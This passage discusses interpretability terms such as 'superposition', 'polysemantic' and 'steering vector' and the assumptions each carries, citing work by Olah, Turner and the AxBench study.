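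"Superposition" was introduced with the clearest warnings, and most authors still call it a hypothesis. The usual mistake is to then reason as if it were established. "Polysemantic" carries few assumptions by itself, because it describes an observation. Using it does require judging that the things a neuron responds to are unrelated, but Olah and colleagues defended that judgement for their main example. The word becomes a problem when an author uses it to mean the explanation as well as the observation.

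Of these terms, "steering vector" carried the fewest untested assumptions. It implies that adding the vector changes a model's output as intended, and almost every paper on the subject tests that, as AxBench did for 500 concepts. The risk is that people infer too much from a success. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, a direction that makes a model refuse requests may be only one part of how the model represents refusal. Turner and colleagues had given a similar warning about weddings in a footnote.
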